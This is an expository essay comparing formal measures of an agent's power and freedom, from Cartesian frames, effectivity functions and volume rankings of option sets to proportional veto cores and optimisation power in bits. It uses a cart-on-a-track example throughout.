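- The agent can ensure S if it has an option a for which a·e is in S for every state e, so that one whole row lies inside S.
- The agent can prevent S if it has an option a for which a·e is outside S for every state e, so that one whole row lies outside S.
- The agent can control S if it can both ensure and prevent it.

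Garrabrant's own example is an agent that may carry an umbrella when the weather may be wet or dry.

| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it at home | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

An agent that must decide before seeing the weather has only the top two rows. It controls whether it carries the umbrella. By taking the umbrella, it can ensure that it has an umbrella or that it rains, but it can't make that false, because no row consists only of the world with sun and no umbrella. An agent that sees the weather first has all four rows, so it also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather. Neither agent controls whether it rains. Information alone therefore adds to an agent's power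 by giving it more options.

Frames describe what an agent could do, but not what it wants or will do. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two options as one if, in every state of the environment, both lead to the same world, so listing the same act twice doesn't increase an agent's power.

### Effectivity functions

Game theorists had a similar idea much earlier, the effectivity function, which *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) traces to Rosenthal (1972) and to Moulin and Peleg (1982). It lists, for each group of players, the sets of outcomes that the group can force. A group can force a set X if its members have a joint strategy that keeps the outcome in X whatever everyone else does. If the group is a single agent and we treat the other players as its environment, the sets it can force are exactly those it can ensure in Garrabrant's sense.

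Infinite sets of outcomes cause an unexpected problem for a theorem by Marc Pauly, which is meant to identify the effectivity functions that could come from an actual game. In *Beyond Ability* (2026), the theorem is that these are exactly the "playable" functions. Playability requires, among other things, that no group can force the impossible, that every group can force the outcome to be one of the possible ones, and that a group that can force the outcome into a set can also force it into any set containing that one. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) instead uses a stricter condition called true playability.

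An example with infinitely many outcomes shows why the stricter condition is necessary. Suppose that any group short of all the players can force exactly the sets that leave out finitely many outcomes, and that all the players together can force exactly the infinite sets. This meets the usual conditions for playability, but no game could produce it. In a game, the choices of all the players together determine a single outcome, so together they could force a set with one member, whereas here they can force only infinite sets. When there are only finitely many outcomes, the usual conditions are enough to ensure that some game produces the powers described.

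### The cart without a measure

An agent with a perfectly accurate launcher faces no uncertainty, so its table has a single column. It can ensure any set that contains at least one point it can reach. An agent that can reach the whole track can therefore ensure every nonempty set of stopping points, while one that can reach only the first half can't ensure that the cart stops beyond halfway. The agent with the longer range has more power because it can ensure everything the other can and more, even though the sets of points they can reach have the same cardinality.

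Now suppose that a draught can push the cart up to 5 centimetres either way, and that the agent can aim anywhere from 5 to 95 centimetres. Each row of its table is a stretch 10 centimetres wide. The agent can ensure that the cart stops in a set only if the set contains such a stretch, so it can ensure that the cart stops in the second half of the track but not at exactly 70 centimetres. Another agent has a heavier cart, which the draught moves by at most 1 centimetre, and can aim anywhere from 1 to 99 centimetres. Every 10-centimetre stretch contains a 2-centimetre one, so this agent can ensure everything the first agent can. It can also ensure that its cart stops between 50 and 52 centimetres, which the first agent can't.

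These comparisons are the same whether we describe the outcomes by launch speed or by stopping distance, because relabelling the outcomes doesn't change which sets contain which others.

Garrabrant also compares whole frames, using a pair of translations called a morphism. One translation takes each option a of the first agent to an option g(a) of the second. The other takes each state f of the second agent's environment to a state h(f) of the first's. The first agent's choice of a in state h(f) must produce the same world, a·h(f), as the second agent's choice of g(a) in state f. If such a pair exists, the second agent is at least as strong as the first, because whenever the first can ensure S by choosing a, the second can ensure S by choosing g(a). Whatever state f the second agent faces, the result is a·h(f), which is in S.

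Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway and then discovers a quick country road with a good view. Mapping each old road to itself gives a morphism from the two-road frame to the three-road frame. The argument works for any number of roads and kinds of weather.

### What inclusion leaves out

In the first section, the order of the weak and strong springs depended on whether we measured by speed or by distance. Set inclusion also avoids this disagreement, because neither spring's set of stopping points contains the other's, so neither agent ranks above the other.

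That seems reasonable for the two springs, but inclusion also fails to rank agents in easier cases. If one agent can reach only the first centimetre of the track, and another can reach everything except the starting point, neither can reach every point the other can. Most people would still say the second agent has more power.

Pairs of agents in which neither can reach every outcome the other can are common. Suppose there are two agents and ten possible outcomes, and a separate fair coin toss decides whether each agent can reach each outcome. The chance that one agent's set of reachable outcomes contains the other's is about 11%. With twenty outcomes it falls to about 0.6%, and it approaches 0 as the number of outcomes grows.

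On a finite track, counting the sets an agent controls gives a better score than counting the sets it can ensure. A track of ten cells has 1,024 sets of cells, including the empty one. An agent with an accurate launcher that can reach every cell can ensure 1,023 of them, but an agent whose dial is stuck at one cell can still "ensure" the 512 sets that contain that cell. The stuck agent controls no sets. An agent with two reachable cells controls 512, one with three controls 768, and one with all ten controls 1,022. On the continuous track this score becomes trivial as well, because every agent with an accurate launcher and at least two reachable points controls equally many sets by cardinality.

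Control also depends on the worst case. In another version of the umbrella example, Garrabrant adds a state in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row now contains the meteor world. The agent can't ensure any set that leaves this world out or prevent any set that includes it, so it controls nothing. Likewise, if the cart's spring might snap and leave the cart at the start, the agent loses all control over where the cart stops. This is true even if the spring snaps in only one launch out of a million, because the frame contains no probabilities.

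The post *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes an operation called "assume", which restricts attention to some of the environment's states. If we assume there is no meteor, the agent has control again. This is often the sensible way to describe the agent's power, but the result depends on which states the analyst excludes.

Whether an agent can ensure every nonempty set of outcomes also depends on what the outcomes include. An accurate launcher can do so only because the outcomes include nothing except the cart's position. If they also included the weather, the same agent could no longer ensure every nonempty set, though its control over the cart would be unchanged. Frames handle this with a function that maps detailed worlds to coarser ones, such as worlds that specify both weather and position to worlds that specify position alone. An agent can ensure a coarse set exactly when it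 can ensure the corresponding detailed one. Adding detail therefore doesn't change which of the original sets the agent can ensure, but it adds new sets, some of which the agent may be unable to ensure.

### Why some axioms lead to counting

Economists who study freedom of choice ask how much freedom an agent has when choosing from a given set of outcomes, called an option set. They usually assume that the agent can get any outcome in the set simply by choosing it, as with an accurate launcher. They look for a ranking that can compare any two option sets, even when neither contains the other.

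Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for such a ranking of finite sets. First, any two sets with a single option each offer equal freedom, because neither offers any choice. Jones and Sugden had suggested this in 1982. Second, two different options offer more freedom than either one alone. Third, by an independence axiom, if an option x belongs to neither A nor B, then A offers at least as much freedom as B exactly when A with x added offers at least as much as B with x added.

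If the ranking is also transitive, it must rank sets by how many options they contain. Suppose the options are travelling by train, bus or bicycle. Train alone and bus alone offer equal freedom. By independence, they still tie when the bicycle is added to each, so train and bicycle together offer the same freedom as bus and bicycle. Repeating this argument shows that any two sets of the same size tie. And since train and bus offer more freedom than train alone, train, bus and bicycle offer more than train and bicycle. In the same way, adding any option to a set increases freedom.

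Pattanaik and Xu called this rule the "naive principle" of counting. Their theorem is useful partly because anyone who rejects the rule has to reject one of the axioms. Independence is the easiest to doubt, because it implies that adding the bicycle makes the same difference whether or not the other options are similar to it.

The argument adds options one at a time, so it never reaches an infinite set. Using cardinality for infinite sets would also conflict with the idea behind the axioms. If an agent that can choose any point on the first half of the track gains the second half, it has more options, but its set of options has the same cardinality. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) makes the same objection to counting. It describes two infinite sets, one of which offers better options than the other throughout, and counting does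 not capture this difference.

### From counting to volume

Infinite option sets are normal in economics. A shopper who can buy any amount of rice and oil within a budget has infinitely many options, which form a triangle on a graph. In *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments*, Pattanaik and Xu (2000) extended the study of freedom to closed, bounded sets like this one, in any number of dimensions. They found that different plausible axioms lead to different types of ranking.

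Xu (2004), in *On ranking linear budget sets in terms of freedom of choice*, considered only budget sets with fixed prices, such as the shopper's triangle. He showed that three axioms together imply that these sets should be ranked by volume, which for two goods is area. Symmetry requires that swapping the goods makes no difference to freedom. Monotonicity requires that a budget set offers more freedom than any smaller one inside it. Invariance of scaling effects requires that changing the goods' units doesn't change the ranking.

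Suppose one budget can buy at most 9 units of rice or 6 of oil, and another can buy at most 6 of rice or 9 of oil. By symmetry they tie. If oil is measured in units one and a half times as large, the budgets become 9 of rice or 4 of oil, and 6 of rice or 6 of oil. By the scaling axiom they still tie, and both triangles have an area of 18. The same steps show that every budget ties with a balanced budget of equal area, and monotonicity ranks the balanced budgets by size.

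*The Freedom Ordering of Budget Sets* argues that "one and a half" of the three axioms behind this result are open to dispute, and proposes comparing budgets by how far they extend in one chosen direction. In the example, if the direction is equal amounts of both goods, the balanced budget offers more freedom, because it can buy 3 units of each and the other only about 2.8. If the direction is three parts rice to one part oil, the order reverses. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of a direction instead of the choice of a measure.

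Savaglio and Vannucci (2006), in *On the Volume-Ranking of Opportunity Sets in Economic Environments*, used a theorem by the mathematicians Klain and Rota to extend the case for volume to finite unions of convex sets, which include most of the option sets that economists normally study. Theorems of this kind show that volume is the only continuous, additive measure that stays the same when we move or rotate a set and that gives size 0 to sets with no thickness. These requirements are natural for a solid object in ordinary space. They are harder to justify for purchases of rice and oil, because rotating a set of purchases replaces amounts of one good with amounts of the other. The published version, by Vannucci and Savaglio (2009), describes the conditions under which volume would measure freedom as "quite unusual".

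The scaling axiom solves only part of the labelling problem. If we measure the cart's track in feet instead of metres, every length changes by the same factor, so every agent keeps its share. But stopping distance is not proportional to launch speed, so an agent's share can depend on which of the two we use to label outcomes. An agent that can stop the cart anywhere up to x = 0.81 controls 81% of the distances but 90% of the speeds. Its rank against another agent that can reach every point up to some limit stays the same, because one agent's set always contains the other's. For agents with unconnected ranges, such as the two springs, even the rank can change.

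### Carter's reply about infinitely many actions

Philosophers encountered the problem of infinity when they debated whether overall freedom can be measured. Hillel Steiner proposed measuring it as the fraction of listed actions that an agent is free to perform. Critics objected that the list is infinite. Someone who can raise an arm by 10 centimetres can also raise it by 5, by 2.5 and so on, so everyone, even a prisoner in a small cell, seems to have infinitely many actions available.

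Ian Carter replied in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) that we can divide space and time into units of equal, finite size and identify actions by the units they involve. A prisoner can then move through fewer units of space than someone outside, even though we could divide either person's movements endlessly.

Carter uses physical units, which resolves the cart's labelling problem in favour of distance. With cells of 1 centimetre, the agent limited to x = 0.81 can reach 81 of 100. If we divided the range of speeds into 100 equal bands instead, it could reach 90 of them, and the two shares would still differ with smaller cells or narrower bands. The grid lets us count an infinite set of outcomes, but the answer still depends on spacing the grid evenly in physical space.

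This choice is principled if freedom means physical room to act, but it is less convincing for other kinds of power. Pressing a button that opens a dam takes up about as much space and time as pressing one that rings a doorbell, so to tell the two agents apart we also have to count the regions that the consequences affect. Carter distinguishes how much freedom someone has from how valuable it is, so he can accept that a small movement can matter greatly.

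### Variety and value

A set can be large without offering much variety. Fayard and colleagues compare a set of ten ways to walk to work with a set containing one way to walk and one way to cycle. The first set is larger, but the second arguably offers more choice. For the cart, a thousand stopping points within one centimetre differ less than two points at opposite ends of the track. Measuring variety requires choosing a standard for how different two outcomes are, the same kind of choice that Jaster's similarity measure required.

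A large set may also contain nothing worth choosing. An option to hop to work on one leg adds little to the freedom of someone who can already walk there. Fayard and colleagues therefore ignore options that are no better than another option in any respect that matters. They measure a set by its dominated region, which contains every combination of levels in those respects that is no better than some available option in any of them.

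In one example, three sets contain options that each have a level on two dimensions of well-being. Set A contains only (10, 3). Set B contains the eight options (1, 8), (2, 7) and so on to (8, 1). Set C contains (2, 10) and (5, 5). The value of an option is the sum of its two levels. Someone who cares only about the result judges a set by its best option. Someone who values choice for its own sake might think a person is free to attain a value only if every combination with that value is available, and so judge a set by the lowest value at which some combination is missing.

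Between these extremes, Fayard and colleagues propose adding up a weight φ(v) over the dominated region, where v is the value of each point. If φ is constant, the total is Xu's volume. The last three rows below use their formula with different weights.

| How we score a set | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | B (8) | C (2) | A (1) |
| Value of the best option | A (13) | C (12) | B (9) |
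| Lowest value with a combination out of reach | B | C | A |
| Area of the dominated region | B (36) | C (35) | A (30) |
| Area weighted by value | C (210) | B (204) | A (195) |
| Area weighted by the square of value | A (1,540) | C (1,476) | B (1,302) |

Each of the three sets ranks first under at least one rule, even though everyone agrees on which options are available and how good each is. The formula makes the disagreement explicit, but the person whose freedom is at issue still has to choose φ. The formula also measures area in the chosen units of well-being, so squaring a dimension would change the area each part of the region contributes.

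Volume can also miss real gains. If someone whose only option is (1, 1) gains (2, 0) as a second option, the dominated region grows only by a line, which has no area. The score stays the same, although the new option is better on one dimension. Fayard and colleagues accept this because they require a higher score only when an improvement adds a region with some thickness.

### The power to exclude a share of the outcomes

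Voting rules can give people power over outcomes by letting them veto some. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed that a group's veto be proportional to its size, so that 30% of the voters could exclude about 30% of the candidates. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) gives a formula for this, in which a group of k out of n voters can veto ⌈mk/n⌉ − 1 of m candidates, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 100 voters and 20 candidates, a group of 30 can veto 5 candidates and a group of 31 can veto 6.

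Subtracting 1 prevents the voters from vetoing every candidate. With two voters and ten candidates, if each voter could veto five, together they might veto all ten. The formula gives each voter only four vetoes.

The proportional veto core is the set of candidates that no group would use its veto to block. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) reports Moulin's proof that the core is never empty. For two voters, the core consists of the candidates that both rank in their top half and for which no alternative is better for both.

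With infinitely many outcomes, "30% of the candidates" has no meaning without a measure. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that want to agree on a written statement when a language model can generate practically endless alternatives. The paper assumes a probability distribution over the statements. A group with a share s of the voters blocks a statement if there is a set of alternatives, with total probability greater than 1 − s + ε, that every member prefers to that statement. The small allowance ε makes blocking slightly harder.

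Without this allowance the core can be empty. Suppose a single voter wants the cart to go as far as possible on a track that includes every point up to but not including 1 metre. Every stopping point has a stretch of better points beyond it, so the voter blocks every outcome. If improvement is measured by distance in metres and ε is 0.1, the points from 0.9 metres onwards remain in the core.

Chooi and colleagues prove that, for any positive ε, the outcomes that no group can block have a total probability of at least ε. In their proof, the voters take turns striking out the outcomes they like least. Suppose there are ten voters and ε is 0.1. Each strikes out 9% of the outcomes by probability, so 10% remain at the end. For three voters to block an outcome, they would all have to prefer more than 80% of the outcomes to it, which leaves less than 20% that they don't all prefer. But together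 they strike out 27%, so one of them must strike out that outcome unless another voter already has. These three therefore can't block any outcome that remains at the end, and the same reasoning applies to every other group.

The distribution determines how much each group can exclude. Ignoring the small allowance, suppose that 15% of the voters want the cart to stop as early as possible. If the distribution is even over distance, they can block every stop beyond 85 centimetres. With the same votes and preferences, they can block every stop beyond about 72 centimetres if the distribution is even over launch speed, because they can then block every speed above 0.85.

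Chooi and colleagues see the dependence on a distribution as useful if voters can accept the distribution as fair. In their example, a language model produces a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. Because the insults are so rare, even a small minority can block them. Some voting rules are designed to ignore duplicates. If voters see all the neutral summaries as interchangeable, such a rule counts 99 of them as one, and a slight majority that prefers an insult could make it win.

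One proposal is to generate statements either with a politically moderate model or by picking a voter at random and asking the model to answer from that voter's point of view. With the second method, the mix of opinions among the voters helps determine the probability of each set of statements, and therefore how much of the outcome space each group can veto.

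## Optimisation power: how improbable the achieved outcome would have been

A probability distribution over outcomes can also measure what a single agent has achieved. If the cart would have gone this far only one time in ten without the agent, the agent has done something fairly unlikely, and one time in a thousand would be more impressive. Optimisation power expresses this improbability in bits. Unlike the size of an option set, it depends on what the agent wants and on how things turn out, so options the agent leaves unused don't increase it.

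### Counting the outcomes that would have been as good

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from an agent's preference ordering over outcomes and a measure on the outcome space. With finitely many outcomes, the measure can be a count. We count the outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved, divide by the total number of outcomes, and take the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. An agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because the fraction is 2/8, and each further bit halves the fraction. The logarithm is useful because the fractions are often tiny. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

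With infinitely many outcomes, a measure μ replaces the count:

optimisation power of x = log₂ [ μ(all outcomes) / μ(outcomes at least as good as x) ]

The measure has to give the whole space a finite size, so length doesn't work for the endless track. If the agent wants the cart to stop early, the points at least as good as any given stopping point cover a finite length of an infinitely long track, so every outcome scores infinitely many bits. If the agent wants the cart to go far, the formula gives infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

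On the one-metre track, we can measure a set of outcomes by its length. Suppose the agent wants the cart to go as far as possible and stops it at x = 0.81. As in the first section, stopping there or further along takes up 10% of the range of speeds and 19% of the range of distances, so the agent scores 3.32 bits by speed and 2.40 bits by distance. For any launch speed v, the two scores differ by log₂(1 + v), which is at most 1 bit. Other labels can change the score by more. If we spread the possibilities evenly over the square of the distance left to the end of the track, every score is twice the score by distance, and the agent at 0.81 gets 4.79 bits.

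If two agents both want the cart to go far and each stops it at a definite point, relabelling doesn't change their order. Every outcome at least as good as the farther stop is also at least as good as the nearer one, so no measure can give the nearer stop a higher score. Relabelling can change the order when agents have different preferences or uncertain results. For an uncertain result, we can average the bits over the outcomes that the agent's action might produce. In the table below, the two measures rank the same three agents in opposite orders.

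| Agent | Bits, even over distance | Bits, even over speed |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the cart to stop early, stops it at 0.16 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| Wants it to go far, stops it at 0.97 half the time and at 0 otherwise | 2.53 | 3.02 |
| Wants it to go far, always stops it at 0.81 | 2.40 | 3.32 |

### Perfect agents and idle ones

An agent that stops the cart exactly at the end of the track has hit a target of length 0, so it scores infinitely many bits by either label. One that stops within a thousandth of a millimetre of the end scores about 20 bits by distance. Treating all stops within the last millimetre as equally good would cap the score at about 10 bits, but the cap would rise if we distinguished outcomes more finely.

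An agent that does nothing still scores above zero on average. Suppose the cart's stopping point is random and evenly spread over the track. The fraction of points that are at least as good is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the average score is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. An idle agent averages only 0.5 bits when there are two equally likely outcomes and 1.09 when there are eight, but with a continuous range of outcomes and no ties, it always averages 1.44 if the measure matches the probabilities. An agent that stops the cart at the half-metre mark every time scores 1 bit, which is less than the average for launching at random. Subtracting 1.44 would give idle agents an average of zero and agents that do worse than chance negative scores.

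### What the bits leave out

We can calculate the score only if we know what the agent wants. If someone tosses a coin 30 times and we suppose that a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, that mind scores 30 bits. We could credit any object with enormous power by deciding afterwards that it wanted whatever happened. Yudkowsky replies that supposing a mind should shorten our description of events. Stating which of the 2³⁰ sequences the mind wanted takes 30 bits, as many as listing the tosses, so supposing a mind explains nothing here. By contrast, we can state a chess player's wish to win in a few words, and it helps us predict many games.

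He also treats a high score as strong evidence that an optimiser is at work. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objects that this repeats a common mistake about p-values, which give the chance, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though the chance of doing so well without one is only 1/1024. The objection seems correct, but it concerns detecting agents and doesn't undermine the score itself.

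Other commenters on the post asked about effort and resources, since the score doesn't depend on how many attempts the agent needed or on whether it achieved an unlikely goal through intelligence or wealth. These are objections to the score as a measure of intelligence, but for a measure of power, it seems right that money counts. Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, reserves the name "optimization power" for a different quantity, the amount of optimisation per unit of time. Its page *Optimization* bases this on physics, where power is energy per unit of time.

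The dependence on preferences is harder to explain away. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) describes two buttons side by side, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the scores differ enormously. By the same reasoning, someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home all day has a great deal of optimisation power, like the prisoner who wants only to sit in his cell. Other definitions reduce this dependence by averaging over many goals.

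### A default distribution in place of an even spread

The even spreads over speed and distance were arbitrary. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces them with a default distribution, the probabilities outcomes would have if the agent didn't act or took some standard action. A score of 2 bits then means the default probability of an outcome at least this good was 1/4. Yudkowsky had the same idea, since he describes the score as how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimisation.

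A default distribution can solve the labelling problem, just as physical chance did for success rates. If the worn launcher fired the cart at all speeds equally often before the agent took over, the agent that reaches 0.81 scores 3.32 bits whether we describe outcomes by speed or by distance.

If nobody launches the cart, however, it stays at the start. With inaction as the default, every other stopping point has probability 0, so an agent that nudges the cart forward by a millimetre and one that sends it to the far end both score infinitely many bits. Allowing a small probability that the cart moves by itself makes the scores finite, but they then depend heavily on how small that probability is. The discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. The robot scores 11 bits if the room had a 1/2048 chance of being tidy without it, but about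 20 bits for the same work if we put that chance at one in a million.

One participant in that discussion argues that finding the right default is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley, California, and hard in a desert. To express that difference in bits, we need to know how likely a taco is to turn up in each place by default, which is close to what we were trying to measure. A reply to related doubts is that we can run a controlled experiment, setting up the same messy room several times, with and without the robot, and recording what happens.

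Estimating the default probability from trials without the agent works well for low scores. But if a result has a default probability of 1/2ᵏ, we need around 2ᵏ such trials to see it once. A thousand trials can support a score of about 10 bits, and for anything much higher we need a theory of how the room or the cart behaves.

### Forgetting the agent

Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, raises a different objection in *Meaning and Agency* (2023). In his example, a friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. Your friend scores highly against an obvious baseline, a driver who turns at random at every junction, but that baseline doesn't match your beliefs. You expect to reach the airport in good time whichever way the car turns, because you believe your friend is competent. To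 construct the baseline, you have to set aside that belief while keeping your other beliefs about the world fixed. Demski accepts that this is often easy in practice, but he suspects that a general procedure would have to detect agents before it could remove them.

The objection matters most if we want to use the score to identify agents. To compare agents we have already identified, we can replace them with a reference agent, which *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes. The reference agent might do nothing or follow a simple rule, and running it in the same environment gives default probabilities for each state at each time.

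The labelling problem then returns, because the score depends on which reference agent is chosen. One reference agent for the cart picks a launch speed at random, and another picks a stopping point at random and launches the cart at the speed that reaches it. An agent that stops the cart at 0.81 scores 3.32 bits against the first and 2.40 bits against the second, and neither reference agent seems more natural.

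Demski's own proposal uses only Alice's honest beliefs, so she doesn't have to imagine a world without Bob. Alice endorses Bob's choice for a given goal if, on learning what he would choose, she would choose the same. If Bob has seen how a coin landed and Alice hasn't, she endorses his guess because she knows he has better information. This test gives only a yes or a no, so Demski suggests comparing agents by asking whose choice Alice would still follow after learning the other agent's choice.

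A commenter showed that this comparison isn't transitive. Suppose Yves sees a hidden coin and reports it wrongly a quarter of the time, Zoe reports it wrongly one time in a hundred, and Xavier says only whether Zoe has made a mistake. Alice follows Yves over Xavier, because she learns nothing about the coin from Xavier's report without Zoe's. She also follows Zoe over Yves. But she doesn't always follow Zoe over Xavier, because Xavier sometimes warns her that Zoe is wrong. So this kind of trust can't always rank agents on a single scale of power.

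### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint avoids the baseline by looking at how a whole system behaves. *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a broad set, called the basin of attraction, towards a smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley still rolls to the bottom if we push it sideways. A program that finds the square root of two by repeated correction still finds it if we overwrite its current estimate while it is running. Billiard balls come to rest too, but moving one ball changes where they end up, so the table isn't an optimising system.

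Yudkowsky judges optimisation by how improbable the final result is, and Flint judges it by robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be. A ball in a valley is a more robust system with a robot programmed to move it to the bottom, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. Flint also considers whether a small change inside the system could give it a different target. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells can make it take the ball elsewhere, but no such small change redirects a ball rolling on its own.

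This approach also avoids a puzzle Daniel Filan raised about the human liver. Someone trying to earn money would earn nothing without a liver, so if we take "no liver" as the default, the liver seems to optimise for money. Flint replies that the person and the surrounding economy form an optimising system, but that we can't in general single out one part as the optimiser. That is a drawback for measuring an agent's power, because we usually want to credit the result to someone. A controlled experiment wouldn't settle whom to credit, since removing any necessary part has the same effect.

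We can compare two systems with the same target without a measure if one system's basin contains the other's. But Flint also requires the target to be small, and with infinitely many configurations, we need a measure to define "small". A target that leaves out only one configuration of the basin is smaller by inclusion, but few people would call the system an optimiser. The score also depends on what counts as a configuration. A program that keeps setting an 8-bit variable to 0 reaches 1 of 256 values. With a 64-bit variable, it reaches 1 of about 18 billion billion, so it seems far more powerful, although its task is hardly more difficult.

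Filan's other example, a bottle cap, shows that the analyst's choice of basin matters as well. The cap keeps water in a tiny part of the space it could otherwise occupy. Flint says that a capped bottle isn't an optimising system, because he takes the basin to be the configurations with the water already inside, which are also the target. If the basin includes configurations with water outside the bottle, whether the system counts as optimising depends on what the cap does. A special cap that lets molecules in but not out would slowly collect the water from a sealed room. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* lists the bottle cap among the field's hard cases and says that no formal definition of an optimising system is currently accepted.

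### Probabilities over whole histories

Measuring a target's size by its probability creates a paradox, because a better operator makes the target more probable and so scores fewer bits. If a skilled operator always stops the cart in the last 10 centimetres, and the probabilities take the operator into account, the target has probability 1 and the operator scores 0 bits. The target is small only under a distribution that ignores the operator, and using such a distribution brings back Demski's objection.

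Entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, has the same difficulty as a measure of power. Low entropy can suggest a powerful agent, because such an agent makes the final state easier to predict, but the standard version for continuous quantities depends on how we label the outcomes. If the cart's stopping point is evenly spread over distance, its entropy is 0 bits when we calculate it from distances and about −0.28 bits when we calculate it from speeds. Relative entropy avoids this by comparing the distribution with an underlying measure, but we again have to choose that measure.

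A more careful construction assigns probabilities to whole histories, or trajectories. Asking how likely a position is seems incomplete, because we usually want to know how likely the system is to pass through that position at a certain time. If time moves in separate steps, a trajectory is an infinite list of positions, one for each step. The basic events are about the position at a single step, such as "the cart is in the first half at step 5", and combining them gives the other events that have probabilities. The probability that the cart is in some region at step 5 is then the total probability of the trajectories in which it is there at that step.

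When time is continuous, this method fails for the set of all conceivable trajectories, because the probability of some important sets, such as the set of all continuous trajectories, is undefined. The usual solution is to consider only continuous trajectories. A target then counts as small if the trajectories that reach it have a low total probability.

The construction determines which events have probabilities, but not what those probabilities are. An even spread would be a poor choice. If the cart's positions at successive steps were independent and each evenly spread over the track, the chance that the cart never jumps more than 10 centimetres in 100 steps would be below 0.2¹⁰⁰. Relative to a preference for smooth movement, an ordinary rolling cart would then score more than 230 bits just for not jumping. The distribution needs to include the cart's physics but leave out the agent.

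On one view of probability, no fact about the world could settle this choice, because only one trajectory will actually happen and the others are possibilities that someone considers. The size of a target then depends on the observer's model of the world, so two observers with different models can give the same agent different scores without either being wrong. This is acceptable if the score is meant to guide an observer's predictions, but less satisfactory if it is meant to measure how much power the agent has.

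When histories are endless, we also have to decide how to compare outcomes that change over time. Suppose one agent gets the cart to the end of the track at once but lets it roll back, and another gets it there slowly and keeps it there. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that we can compare the states they reach at a chosen time, their best states or their worst states, and that a preference ordering over states doesn't determine which comparison to use.

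### From rankings to utilities

The same post notes that a ranking alone isn't enough to compare agents whose results are uncertain, such as one that always gets the second-best outcome and one with an even chance of the best and the third best. Average scores in bits allow the comparison, but they depend on the default distribution and may not match the agent's own preferences. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default, and their values to the agent are 0, 3 and 4. An agent that always gets the 3 scores 0.58 bits. An agent with an even chance of 0 or 4 averages 0.79 bits, although the average value it gets is only 2.

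A utility function gives each outcome a number such that the agent prefers gambles with higher average numbers. Its unit and zero point are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, so a measure of power shouldn't depend on them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that uses utilities and has the same standing as Claude Shannon's measure of information in bits.

One attempt measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome. It then takes the fraction of the default average that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and converts that fraction into bits. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 10 and 20, the best one provides two thirds of the average, so achieving it scores 0.58 bits. But outcomes that never happen can change the score. If we add an outcome with utility −1000 and probability 0, the three utilities become 1000,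 1010 and 1020 above the worst, and the score rises to 1.57 bits.

By the formula the post describes, adding an ever more terrible made-up outcome moves the score towards the 1.58 bits that the ranking alone would give. The post says instead that a sufficiently terrible one can make the score arbitrarily low. Either way, the measure is unsatisfactory because an impossible disaster can cancel the influence of utilities. If utilities have no lower limit, there is no worst outcome to measure from.

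John Wentworth had earlier connected utilities with bits by giving each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. Maximising expected utility then means minimising the average number of bits needed to record the outcome, using a code optimised for that distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that the number of bits saved equals the gain in expected utility, so doubling every utility doubles the bits saved. The construction also assumes finitely many outcomes. On the endless track, if infinitely many cells have the same utility, their probabilities would have to be equal and couldn't add up to 1, as in the fair infinite lottery.

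### Six requirements and what they imply

We can approach the problem from the other side by listing the properties that a measure should have. Take a default distribution, the distribution that results from the agent's action, and a utility function over finitely many outcomes. Six requirements seem reasonable:

- The score changes only slightly when the probabilities or utilities change slightly.
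- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
- The score is 0 if the action leaves expected utility at its default level.
- An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
- If the agent chooses randomly between two actions, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by the probabilities of choosing them.

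Yudkowsky's measure satisfies only the two requirements about rescaling utilities and the one about averages. It can rank a worse action higher, as it does for the agent that gambles between 0 and 4, and it can give a positive score when nothing has improved, as it does for idle agents.

By a theorem, the only measures that satisfy all six requirements are expected values, under the agent's action, of the original utility function with a different unit and zero point. The requirement about averages means that each outcome has its own score and that an action's score is the average of these. Since higher expected utility must give a higher score, the outcome scores rank every gamble in the same order as the utilities do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two sets of numbers that rank all gambles in the same order can differ only in unit and zero point. The requirement about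 unchanged expected utility then sets the zero point at the default average.

For example, we could divide the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. If utility is distance along a one-metre track and the chosen outcomes are its two ends, a gain of 25 centimetres would score 0.25.

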